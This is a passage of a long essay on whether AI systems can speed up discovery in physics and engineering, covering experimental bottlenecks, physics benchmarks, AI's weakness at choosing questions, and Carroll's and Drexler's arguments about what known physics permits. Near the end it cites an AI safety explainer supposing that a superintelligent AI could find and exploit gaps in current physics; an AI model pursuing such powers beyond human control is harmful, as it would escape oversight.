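In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look at a later stage. They divide progress into four steps, each with its own speed limit: a new method, a product based on it, the first users, and the wider changes in organizations and law that let everyone benefit. In a follow-up guide to the essay, they argue that a system that improves its own design does not remove limits outside it. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

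Most of this concerns how fast inventions spread, so it applies more to engineering designs than to theories. An aircraft wing must pass certification, and somebody must build a factory to make it, but a theory of quantum gravity can be right without anyone buying or licensing it.

Their view also covers how AI systems learn, where it is easier to test. Narayanan thinks that learning to handle unusual cases will often require doing real tasks in real organizations. The usual example is the self-driving car, which, as a Prospect article about the two notes, needs experience of rare events such as a box falling off the lorry in front. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Cotra asks what would change his mind. He names truly convincing simulations, and AI systems that learn from games and other simulated settings and then cope well with open-ended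 tasks.

The rubidium experiment is a small piece of evidence against Narayanan's first point, because Claude is a general model that learned mostly from text and code, and it can run a physics experiment. But Narayanan also stresses the consequences of errors, and a badly chosen laser pulse has almost none. He would expect AI agents to do well in experiments like this and worse at running a chemical plant.

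### Getting more from each experiment

Some people doubt that experiments will hold AI back much. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to Amodei on the forum LessWrong, notes that he expects even much smarter systems to add relatively little, because other limits will take over. The writer doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of those limits have no way around them. There are at least four ways to try to get around them.

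An AI system could choose experiments better. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds is causing a fault, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If the compounds can be tested together, a researcher can rule out half of the remaining ones each week and finish in ten weeks. This fiftyfold gain comes from thinking alone, and the simple speed-up formula leaves it out. It depends on having a test that splits the possibilities, which quantum gravity researchers mostly lack. The physicist in Science 2.0 suggests having AI systems work out what each proposed theory predicts, then separate the tests that a university bench, an existing telescope or a foreseeable accelerator could do from those that nobody could afford.

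Old data may also hold unnoticed results. One hope of the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is an AI that learns the Standard Model and then finds anomalies in the data that point to new physics. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit writes in *Some Notes on AI* that this doesn't look promising, though he says he has no expertise in AI. One reason for caution is that archives contain only what people decided to keep. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and each of the two largest detectors permanently records only a few thousand of those crossings. Software and electronics reject the rest within seconds, using rules that physicists wrote with particular theories in mind. If the new physics was in the rejected crossings, reasoning can't recover it. Noah Smith, an economics writer who expects AI to make breakthroughs, accepts in Noahpinion's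 *A conversation with Claude* that both people and AI systems will struggle to do more than conjecture where data are sparse.

Many laboratories can work in parallel. Amodei argues that most of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. In physics, researchers can sometimes observe many particles at once instead of waiting for one to change. Some theories imply that protons decay, but so rarely that any one proton would last immensely longer than the age of the universe. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan therefore monitors tens of thousands of tonnes of water, which contain more than 10³³ protons. It has detected no decay so far, which has already counted against some theories. This method works because the protons are independent of one another, so it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

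The last way is to train a neural network to imitate the slow calculation. A network trained on many results from density functional theory can often estimate the next one thousands of times faster, which lets researchers simulate far larger pieces of material. But the network also copies the errors in its training data. If the original method predicts half of silicon's true band gap, the network will too. Researchers can correct such errors with more accurate calculations or with measurements, and the measurements again come from a laboratory. Learned simulators therefore greatly reduce the number of experiments in fields where many good measurements exist, but reduce it much less for materials unlike any that people have made.

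### Waiting that nobody can shorten

Colliders take a long time to build, and the events physicists look for in them are rare. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring. Only about one proton collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many collisions, which the machine produces at a fixed rate. Better analysis can extract more information from each collision, but only up to a limit.

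Some proposed tests would need machines far too large to build. Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* (2025) cites the physicist Brian Greene's remark that a direct test of string theory, one candidate for quantum gravity, would need an accelerator as big as a galaxy. In a ring the size of the Milky Way, a particle moving at almost the speed of light would take about 300,000 years to complete one lap. An AI system could still help by finding an indirect test, as astronomers do when they use black holes and exploding stars to study energies that no accelerator reaches.

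Astronomers have to wait for slow or rare events in the sky. They detected the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit only because they had kept records for many decades. The last exploding star in our galaxy that people are known to have seen with the naked eye appeared in 1604. LISA, a space observatory for gravitational waves that the Science 2.0 article's author is helping to prepare, is due for launch in about 2035 and will then need years to observe its slowest sources.

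Endurance tests are the closest equivalent in engineering. A maker of turbine blades may want to know how far a hot alloy stretches under load over 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years. Testing a hundred samples for a thousand hours each gives the same total but doesn't answer the question, because the damage in the tenth year may differ from the damage in the first six weeks. Engineers often raise the temperature to speed up ageing, then calculate back to normal conditions. This works as long as the extra heat causes the same kind of damage faster, and checking that requires comparing the result with a part that has aged at the ordinary rate.

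## The view that AI answers questions well but does not yet pose the important ones

Someone has to decide that a measurement is worth making before anyone waits years for it. In theoretical physics, such decisions can take up most of the job. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, has nearly finished his work by the time he has something to calculate. He told Understanding AI that in his area "the vast majority of the work is figuring out what to do." John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But The News International quotes him as saying that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he calls "very artistic." He thinks it is not yet clear whether AI can do research from start to finish.

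### From equations to predictions

Nineteen years contain almost exactly 235 lunar months. An ancient astronomer who noticed this could forecast new moons without knowing why the Moon moves. Kepler later wrote equations for the planets' orbits, and Newton found principles from which those equations follow. Shalyt and colleagues think the most visible AI contributions to physics have come in the reverse order. Early programs, such as BACON in the 1970s and later Eureqa, the Cornell program that Yudkowsky dismissed as mostly rigged, searched for formulas that a person could read. The most celebrated later systems predict accurately without giving any formula. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and GraphCast forecasts the weather from patterns in large amounts of data, so their methods are closer to the ancient astronomer's than to Newton's.

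Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what people chose to build. A network that predicts well is immediately useful, and methods that rely on more data and computing have often outperformed methods with theory built in. They admit that their history is rough. Kepler believed he was explaining the planets, and Maxwell first reached his equations for electricity and magnetism using imaginary spinning vortices, which he later dropped.

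The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them well without finding even Newton's law. This is a small example of the problem, and it also counts against one remedy that Shalyt and colleagues suggest. They hope that a network trained on many kinds of measurement at once, such as orbits and the bending of starlight, would have to find a principle that covers them all.

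Language models fit the trend away from equations less well, because they write out formulas and derivations. Shalyt and colleagues themselves list the formula from Strominger's gluon project among AI's new equations. So the trend describes AI up to about 2024 better than AI in late 2026.

AI systems have produced new solutions and new equations, but Shalyt and colleagues know of no case in which one successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework. They say current systems are good at judging how well a hypothesis fits the data, and increasingly good at working out what a given theory implies. They find a third kind of reasoning missing, in which a physicist guesses a principle, builds a theory that obeys it and only then looks for a test. Paul Dirac worked this way in 1928, when he looked for an equation for the electron that would satisfy both quantum mechanics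 and special relativity. His equation had extra solutions that seemed to describe a particle with the opposite charge, and Carl Anderson found that particle, the positron, in 1932.

Shalyt and colleagues also say that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity. This is slightly overstated, since the orbit helped him reject his 1913 draft of the theory, but it would not have led anyone to the idea that space is curved on its own.

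### Taste

Shalyt and colleagues reject the explanation that AI does not yet pose important questions because it lacks creativity. They point to OpenAI's 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. They argue that a system can easily produce new ideas if it can search widely enough. It is much harder to estimate beforehand how much work an idea will take, whether it will be useful and whether anyone could test it. The best physicists have a "gut feeling" for this, but models have little to learn it from, because physicists seldom write it down and published papers mostly leave out the ideas they dropped.

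Shalyt and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse. A language model learns to predict the most likely next word, and further training on people's ratings steers it towards answers that seem sensible. But ideas that overturn a field usually seem wrong to its experts. Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, and Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller spent years on materials that most of their colleagues thought unpromising before they discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986.

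Chandra and colleagues describe something similar from using AI agents in their own research. Physicists roughly agree on what makes a problem interesting, but when the researchers asked agents for new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find dull. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, but the researchers found that agents are not good at this. They could not quantify these impressions and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Can AI solve physics' biggest mystery quantum gravity?*, the string theorist Ashoke Sen similarly said that AI sometimes produces results but needs human intervention, and that he expects this to last for some time.

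The value of taste in choosing ideas depends on how much time and money it takes to try one. Suppose a physicist has a thousand ideas, two of them good, and each takes a month to work through. If she tries them in random order, she will need about 28 years on average to reach the first good one. If her taste narrows the list to twenty that include both good ones, she will need about seven months on average. An AI agent with no taste that works through each idea in an hour, for three dollars, can finish the original list in six weeks for 3,000 dollars.

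This is a good reason to expect fast answers to make up for some of the missing judgement. But someone must still look through a thousand calculations and recognize the few that matter. Physicists already struggle to keep up with the extra papers that AI has helped to produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, speaking to Understanding AI, compared these papers to an endless buffet and asked how much anyone can digest.

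### Problems that come with a question

Most tests of AI in physics use problems that people have already posed, and the results are now excellent. Chandra and colleagues built their test, TheoPhysEval, from unpublished work. Some contributors used results from their own notes, but more changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and other experts would probably have needed several. The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they extend known techniques and don't need great originality.

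OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Without web access Astra still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. According to Understanding AI, they showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked, found that Astra was right each time and corrected their work. One of the experts, Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, now runs one of his old papers through the model every day to look for errors.

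No agent solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. It was the only one of the fifty that clearly required working back from behaviour to a law, as much of a theorist's work does. But it also depended on some play with the wording, so the failure is weak evidence that agents can't do this kind of work.

Some earlier tests had made AI look far worse at physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six of these tests. One was CritPt, a set of research-level problems published in September 2025 in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32 percent on it. After the physicists worked out their own solutions, repaired unclear questions and dropped two they could not repair, the model scored 87.5 percent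 on the remaining 54. The other tests had similar faults. In one, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same number as √6P/18. The physicists examined about 250 supposedly wrong answers across the six tests, and only 12 were real errors in physics.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high. On four of the tests, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong every time, so they would have missed any wrong answer marked right because of a faulty answer key. The main result does not depend on this. On CritPt, better grading alone raised the score to 83 percent on the 56 problems they checked.

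*OpenProblemBench* used 82 problems that nobody had solved. Four AI judges credited Astra with solving between 9 and 15 of them, an average of 14 percent, and all four agreed on eight. They also found substantial partial progress in about 70 percent of cases. No human expert has yet checked the verdicts. According to one judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems, but this gap reflects the choice of problems more than a difference between the subjects. The mathematics list includes Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, while some physics problems only ask for an extension of a recent result.

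The fall from 98 percent to 14 percent shows that unsolved problems are harder, but it is little evidence about whether AI can pose questions, because each of the 82 problems came with its background, the progress so far and the conditions for a solution. Some successes did involve a little reframing, though someone else had set the goal. One problem was to find exactly when connected paths begin to spread across a certain random lattice, and its usual formulation can produce negative probabilities. Astra reformulated it by grouping the pieces of the lattice differently so that the negative values cancelled, and all four judges accepted its proof.

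### Worlds with invented laws

Known physics is a poor test of discovery because language models were trained on text that describes it. Several groups have therefore simulated worlds with different laws and asked AI systems to find those laws.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds, including some with invisible particles and others with an extra dimension. Over several rounds, the AI system decides where to place test particles and sees noisy records of how they move. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation. The system passes a world if its predictions have an error below 10 percent and an AI judge scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but passed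 only 36 percent of the worlds at least once in five attempts. The researchers think it tended to settle on an equation early and then adjust the constants. The models failed most consistently on worlds with something hidden, such as unseen particles. Those worlds most resemble frontier research in physics, where astronomers infer dark matter from the motion of visible objects.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gave models everyday descriptions of phenomena instead of measurements. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force depends on speed instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 in one based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In that last world they nearly always predicted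 the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained a mistake, the model's review listed none.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues combined invented laws with real data. They collected 118 problems from six sciences, each with a published formula. For the invented version, they changed the formula, for example by adding a term, and hid it in a simulator that the model could query. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 percent of cases, and the average across 14 models was about 12 percent. The models recovered the published part of the law 92 percent of the time when all of them could recite the formula and 61 percent when none could, but being able to recite it made no difference to how often they found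 the whole law.

In the real version, models had to find a formula that fitted unseen data better than the best published one. On average, GPT-6 roughly tied with the published formulas. It beat them on 59 percent of the 46 problems where no model could recite the published formula. This is good evidence that AI can now find useful equations when someone supplies the data and the variables. But a formula that fits better isn't always better science. For one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

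The models were also poor judges of their own work, which matters for anyone hoping that inexpensive computation will replace taste. When GPT-5.4-mini picked the formula it considered best from five it had produced, 60 percent of the time another was better on either fit or scientific soundness and no worse on the other. Newer models may be better at this. Within a single run, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually submitted a formula that fitted nearly as well as the best one they had tried.

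### Exploring without a question

In all these simulated worlds, the researchers told the model that there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds that information in an October test called LongChang. The model is placed in a simulated glass room with a few balls and boxes. It can push, throw and hold things, wait, and build simple instruments. The researchers explained these actions, then asked it only to explore freely and report what it learned. Fourteen of the fifteen rooms each have one altered law, and the other is ordinary. In one altered room, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a constant force drives the red ball north, but the force stops for ten units of time whenever someone pushes or throws anything.

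Of 12 models, only GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries, in 16.7 percent of its runs, or about 7 out of 42. In one run, Astra saw a red ball start to move by itself, postponed its planned collision test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but carried on with its plan.

The zeros for the other eleven are a little harsh. To count, a report had to state the complete law, including when it applied, and the model's experiments had to support every claim in the report. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in a sixth of its runs but never met the standard of evidence. That standard has a purpose, though, since in the ordinary room an AI judge rejected 36 percent of all reports for claiming an altered law that wasn't there or giving unsupported explanations.

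In the most useful test for this debate, the researchers gave Astra a question by telling it that the room might have altered laws and adding a clue about the one it faced. Its success rate rose to 28.6 percent, or about 12 of 42 runs. If finding the question were the main obstacle, the clue should have helped much more, and with so few runs, some of the increase could be chance. Astra still failed in about 30 runs, mostly because it found part of a law and left the rest unsettled. It also stopped early, after about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500, sometimes with questions still open. This fits the complaint by Shalyt and colleagues that AI systems don't stay with a puzzle long enough.

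No people have tried the rooms, so nobody knows what a good score is. The rooms are also simpler than a laboratory because each has a single oddity, and it always matters. A working physicist sees odd readings every week, most of them caused by faulty equipment, and has to decide which ones deserve a month of attention.

### The Einstein test

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another test, in which an AI system is trained only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla tried this in March in a project called Machina Mirabilis, which Shalyt and colleagues mention only as an attempt. They describe a version in which the system receives the observations available before relativity, along with some requirements that any theory must meet.

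The cutoff date for the training text matters a great deal. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had asked in print whether gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, although Einstein did not learn to use it until about 1912. A system that reached general relativity from text up to 1911 would have done something extraordinary, but it would have been answering a question that Einstein had already begun to pose. A test of whether AI can pose the question should use only text from before 1907, when he first connected gravity with acceleration. Supplying the system with requirements, as Shalyt and colleagues would, raises the same difficulty, because choosing the right ones was much of Einstein's achievement.

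The test also has practical problems. A new edition of an old textbook may have a preface that mentions Einstein, and a few such leaks could spoil the test. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from, so a model trained on it would probably be weaker at everything, including algebra. If it failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked Einstein's judgement or had too little training data. Success would be much more informative if the questioner didn't steer the model, but anyone running the test knows the answer and could easily hint at it.

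### Three replies

The most common reply is that scores have risen very fast. About six months before TheoPhysEval appeared, Suvrat Raju, one of its organizers, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but not published, and the model failed. In September the best models were solving about 60 percent of TheoPhysEval's problems, and within weeks Astra had solved nearly all of them. Raju told Understanding AI that there would be no second version, because the contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could. In *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.4 passed 1 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 22 percent.

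All of those tests gave the models the question. On LongChang, eleven models scored zero and the newest OpenAI model scored 17 percent. The test is too new to show a trend, but these results look rather like those of *DiscoverPhysics* when most models could barely start. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 but not the stronger Opus 5.5. It would be surprising if 17 percent were still the top score in a year.

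Another reply is that AI systems could learn taste. Wiemann and colleagues note that models passed far more worlds in five attempts than in one, which suggests that reinforcement learning could raise the scores. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and a program rewards its successes. They warn that this might not make a model better at science in general. Simulated worlds can supply endless practice, and Yang and colleagues already use an AI system to design new rooms based on earlier mistakes. Astra solved none of the three new rooms they tried. Shalyt and colleagues suggest training AI systems to propose questions and to hold on to unpopular ideas. They also want software that adopts temporary principles, works out their consequences and changes them when the results conflict with the data.

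A model that practises in such worlds learns to find what a designer has hidden, but it may not learn which of many true and puzzling facts are important. The history of science might be better training for that. The literature contains many thousands of questions from the 1970s and 1980s whose outcomes are now known, and a model could practise predicting which of them led to further progress. Its predictions would partly reflect fashion, since physicists also cite work because its topic is popular. Even so, the possibility of such practice gives some reason to think that taste could be trained.

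The last reply is that AI systems needn't pose questions because people can, and this already works. The writer Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate a particle collision to a precision nobody in his old field had achieved. Anthropic's Claude did it for one or two thousand dollars, though Peter Woit notes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Claude appears to have used known methods. People also posed Strominger's gluon problem. This arrangement suits engineering design even better, because someone who wants an antenna already knows what it is for.

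Answering questions well helps less when people are asking the wrong question. When nineteenth-century astronomers asked for the orbit of Vulcan, the question was precise and anyone with a telescope could have checked the answer. An excellent calculator would have supplied an orbit and refined it with new data, without getting any closer to general relativity. Researchers in quantum gravity may also be asking the wrong question.

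### What would settle it

One clear success would refute the view. An AI system would have to start from published data and theories and, without a hint, propose a principle that no physicist had suggested. It would then have to use the principle to predict a number that measurements later confirmed. Physicists would want to see everything people had typed into the system, to be sure that it had posed the question itself.

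No single failure could confirm the view, because the next model might succeed, but a pattern of failures would be more convincing. Shalyt and colleagues point out that if AI systems learned to find simple theories in invented worlds, and rediscovered known ones from old texts, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world, the reason might be that the remaining physical theories are too complicated to find or impossible to test.

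Having AI compete for telescope time would be a quicker check, and it would directly test how well AI chooses questions. Astronomers compete for observing time by proposing something to look at and explaining why it matters. The committees for the Hubble Space Telescope do not see the applicants' names and reject most proposals. With the committees' agreement, AI systems could submit their own proposals. If the committees accepted these about as often as astronomers' proposals, and the resulting observations were about as fruitful, it would be hard to maintain that AI can only answer questions.

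## The view that the large gains lie in designs within known physics

On one view, most of the practical gains from very capable AI will come from requests for better designs, such as a lighter bridge or a longer-lasting battery, because the known laws of nature permit far more than anyone has built and undiscovered laws would be of little use to builders. The person making such a request has already chosen the problem, so an AI system can help without judging which problems are worth solving, and it may not need any new laws.

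The argument about undiscovered laws comes from the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the laws governing the particles in everyday objects. He does not think physics is nearly finished, since nobody knows what dark matter is. He also does not think that understanding particles explains psychology or economics.

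### Why a useful new force would already have shown up

A plumber can predict how water flows through a pipe without knowing that water consists of molecules. At the scale of a pipe, a few measured numbers, such as density and viscosity, contain everything about the molecules that matters. An effective field theory treats particles in a similar way. It describes them accurately up to some energy, and whatever happens above that energy affects the description only through measured numbers, such as masses and charges, and through corrections that shrink as the energy falls. The largest of these corrections is roughly

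$$\text{relative size of correction} \approx \frac{E}{\Lambda}$$

where *E* is the energy of the particles and Λ is the energy up to which physicists have tested the theory. Carroll sets Λ at 10¹¹ electronvolts, which the Large Hadron Collider has explored thoroughly. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle. At ten electronvolts, the correction would be about one part in ten billion. It reaches one percent only at 10⁹ electronvolts, Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life, which includes the nuclear reactions in the Sun. The estimate assumes that no correction has an unusually large number in front of it. That is an expectation and not a theorem, though experiments support it.

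Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It failed for strong gravity, but it could also have failed for very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and only measurements could show which. An effective field theory has a stated range in which it applies, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (the principle that distant events do not directly affect one another) hold within that range. Physicists expect even a quite different ultimate theory, such as string theory, to look like an effective field theory at low energies.

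The known particles could still have unknown companions. Suppose a new particle X pushes on electrons hard enough to matter in a machine. Quantum field theory has a property called crossing symmetry, which connects that push to a different event:

$$e^- + X \to e^- + X \quad\text{is related to}\quad e^- + e^+ \to X + \bar X$$

The left side shows an electron and an X bouncing off each other. The right side shows an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, turning into an X and an anti-X. So sufficiently energetic collisions between ordinary particles can also produce anything that interacts appreciably with ordinary matter.

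Physicists have looked for such particles, including ones that leave no track. The Large Electron-Positron Collider produced millions of Z bosons. These heavy particles decay quickly, and each additional kind of particle they could decay into would make them decay faster. The measured decay rate matches 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and physicists know of three. This rules out another particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves would be useless as a building material. Trillions pass through a person every second, but Carroll estimates that only about one interacts with the body in a lifetime.

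Colliders could have missed a heavier particle, but it would have to be rare. If it were common, its total mass would exceed that of dark matter, which astronomers have estimated from its gravity. For particles heavier than 10¹¹ electronvolts, this allows at most about three per litre of space. The other possibility is a force too weak between individual particles for colliders to detect, but which adds up over large objects, as gravity does. Experimenters have searched for such a force by measuring the forces between objects made of different materials. At distances of a millimetre or more, it must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity, which is itself too weak for people to notice between everyday objects.

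Carroll concludes that discoveries of new particles or forces are unlikely to lead to new technology. The pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last new particle or force that anyone put to use. Hospital scanners now routinely use the positron, found in 1932, but nobody has built anything with the Higgs boson. New particles would either need a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to produce and vanish almost at once, or interact so weakly that nobody could manipulate them. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for well over half a century.

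### What the known laws permit

Carroll's argument need not be discouraging, because engineers are far from exhausting what the known laws allow. A carbon-carbon bond has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, while fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 18 million, and no power station yet runs on fusion. The American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, developed a method called exploratory engineering for studying the gap between what physical law allows and what engineers can build. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that this kind of design leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does.

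His favourite example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. The speed a rocket gains depends on the speed of its exhaust and on how much of its mass is fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here *m₀* is the mass at launch and *m₁* the mass when the fuel has run out. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With a modern hydrogen engine, whose exhaust moves at about 4.4 kilometres a second, the rocket must be 8.5 times as heavy at launch as when it reaches orbit. That is difficult but possible with known materials. As Fourmilab's review of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* points out, Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems. The first satellite flew 54 years after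 he published the equation.

An exploratory engineer has an advantage over a scientist, who must explain whatever nature provides. The engineer needs only one design that works, and can choose one that is easy to analyse and leave wide margins for error. Drexler stresses in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that such a design sets a lower limit on what is possible. It doesn't show when anybody could build it or whether they could afford to. The Fourmilab reviewer thinks, for example, that engineers could almost certainly build an accelerator around the equator, given a few decades and unlimited funds.

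Drexler applied the method at length in *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes factories that build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists what Drexler considered feasible, including a device that performs a million such operations a second and a system that assembles a kilogram of product in under three hours. The devices would be fast because they are small. The book's robot arm contains about four million atoms, so if it placed one atom per operation, a million times a second, it would handle its own weight in four seconds, far less time than an arm in a car factory takes.

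### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such machines were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a chemical reaction involves around ten atoms, that there isn't room for enough fingers to hold them all, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints the letters in which the two men debated this.

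Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, much as an enzyme positions the molecules it joins, and the atoms would not need to be held because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors to bring molecules together in a vacuum. The molecules would meet only where the machine put them, which would prevent most unwanted reactions.

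Smalley made his best objection in his final letter. He granted that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but said it is seldom the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list." Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, a designer could choose other conditions or another product. In 2003 neither could point to many experiments.

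Experimenters have since put some reactions on the list. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, stood single molecules, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms, upright on a surface and moved a flat-topped silicon chip over them. They turned off the voltage, lowered the chip until a carbon bonded to the silicon, and pulled the chip away, which detached the pair from the molecule. This put the carbon where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and lengthened some of the pairs into chains of four. The researchers work for the company CBN Nano Technologies, and two of them, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, are old allies of Drexler.

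A companion experiment by the same company bears more directly on the dispute. On bare silicon, the tool molecule left its carbon behind only about 54 percent of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) swapped one germanium atom in the tool for carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Redesigning the tool this way is what Drexler meant by choosing other conditions, and Smalley was wrong if he thought precise chemistry needs a liquid or something like an enzyme.

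The list is still short, though, and the experiments were done at 4 to 77 degrees above absolute zero. At 93 percent a step, the chance of a hundred steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand, whereas Drexler expected errors to be as rare as those of a computer's switches. No machine in these experiments built another machine. Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler, judges *Nanosystems* fairly in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors and no obvious breach of physical law, but he sees serious difficulties. The book is therefore good evidence that known physics leaves a lot of room for new designs, and weaker evidence that the factory it describes would work.

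### Everything the laws allow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point of such progress technological maturity. *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of his *Deep Utopia*, describes it as a state in which people's control over nature is close to the maximum possible, though physical limits remain. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom also conjectures that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as they don't stop developing science and technology. The conjecture doesn't include a date. If Carroll is right, we can already sketch much of technological maturity, because we don't need new laws to work out how strong a cable or how efficient an engine could be.

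David Deutsch goes further than Bostrom. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if nobody could ever do something, whatever they knew, that failure would be a regularity in nature, and that because regularities have explanations in terms of laws, a law would forbid it.

Deutsch means the true laws, which may differ from the known ones, and he expects today's best theories to need correcting. He therefore allows that new physics might make new technology possible, which Carroll thinks is ruled out for practical purposes. The two need not disagree about batteries and bridges, because a deeper theory that left the behavior of ordinary matter unchanged would not permit a better battery.

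Deutsch's claim is weak because "with the right knowledge" doesn't address how long the knowledge would take to find. A small protein is a chain of 100 links, each of 20 possible kinds, so there are about 10¹³⁰ small proteins. One of them may well break down a stubborn plastic. No physical law forbids such a protein, but there are too many candidates for any computer to try them all. A better reasoner would help with this search in a way that new fundamental physics would not.

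### Physics has seemed finished before

Carroll concedes in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) that physicists are infamous for announcing that they have nearly worked everything out, shortly before a revolution. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether the leading minds of many periods, including physicists after Newton, wouldn't have made the same claim as Carroll. The physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that most of the basic principles of physics were probably settled. Others discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896.

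People make the same argument about AI. An explainer on AI safety, *What could a superintelligent AI do*, points out that observations also supported Newton's theory of gravity until some contradicted it. A superintelligent system might therefore find a discrepancy in present physics and use it to do things that now seem impossible.

The usual reply is that new laws agree with the old ones wherever people had tested the old ones. Einstein's equations turn into Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low, which is why his correction to Mercury's orbit was so small. Quantum mechanics likewise gives the same answer as Newton's laws for a thrown ball.

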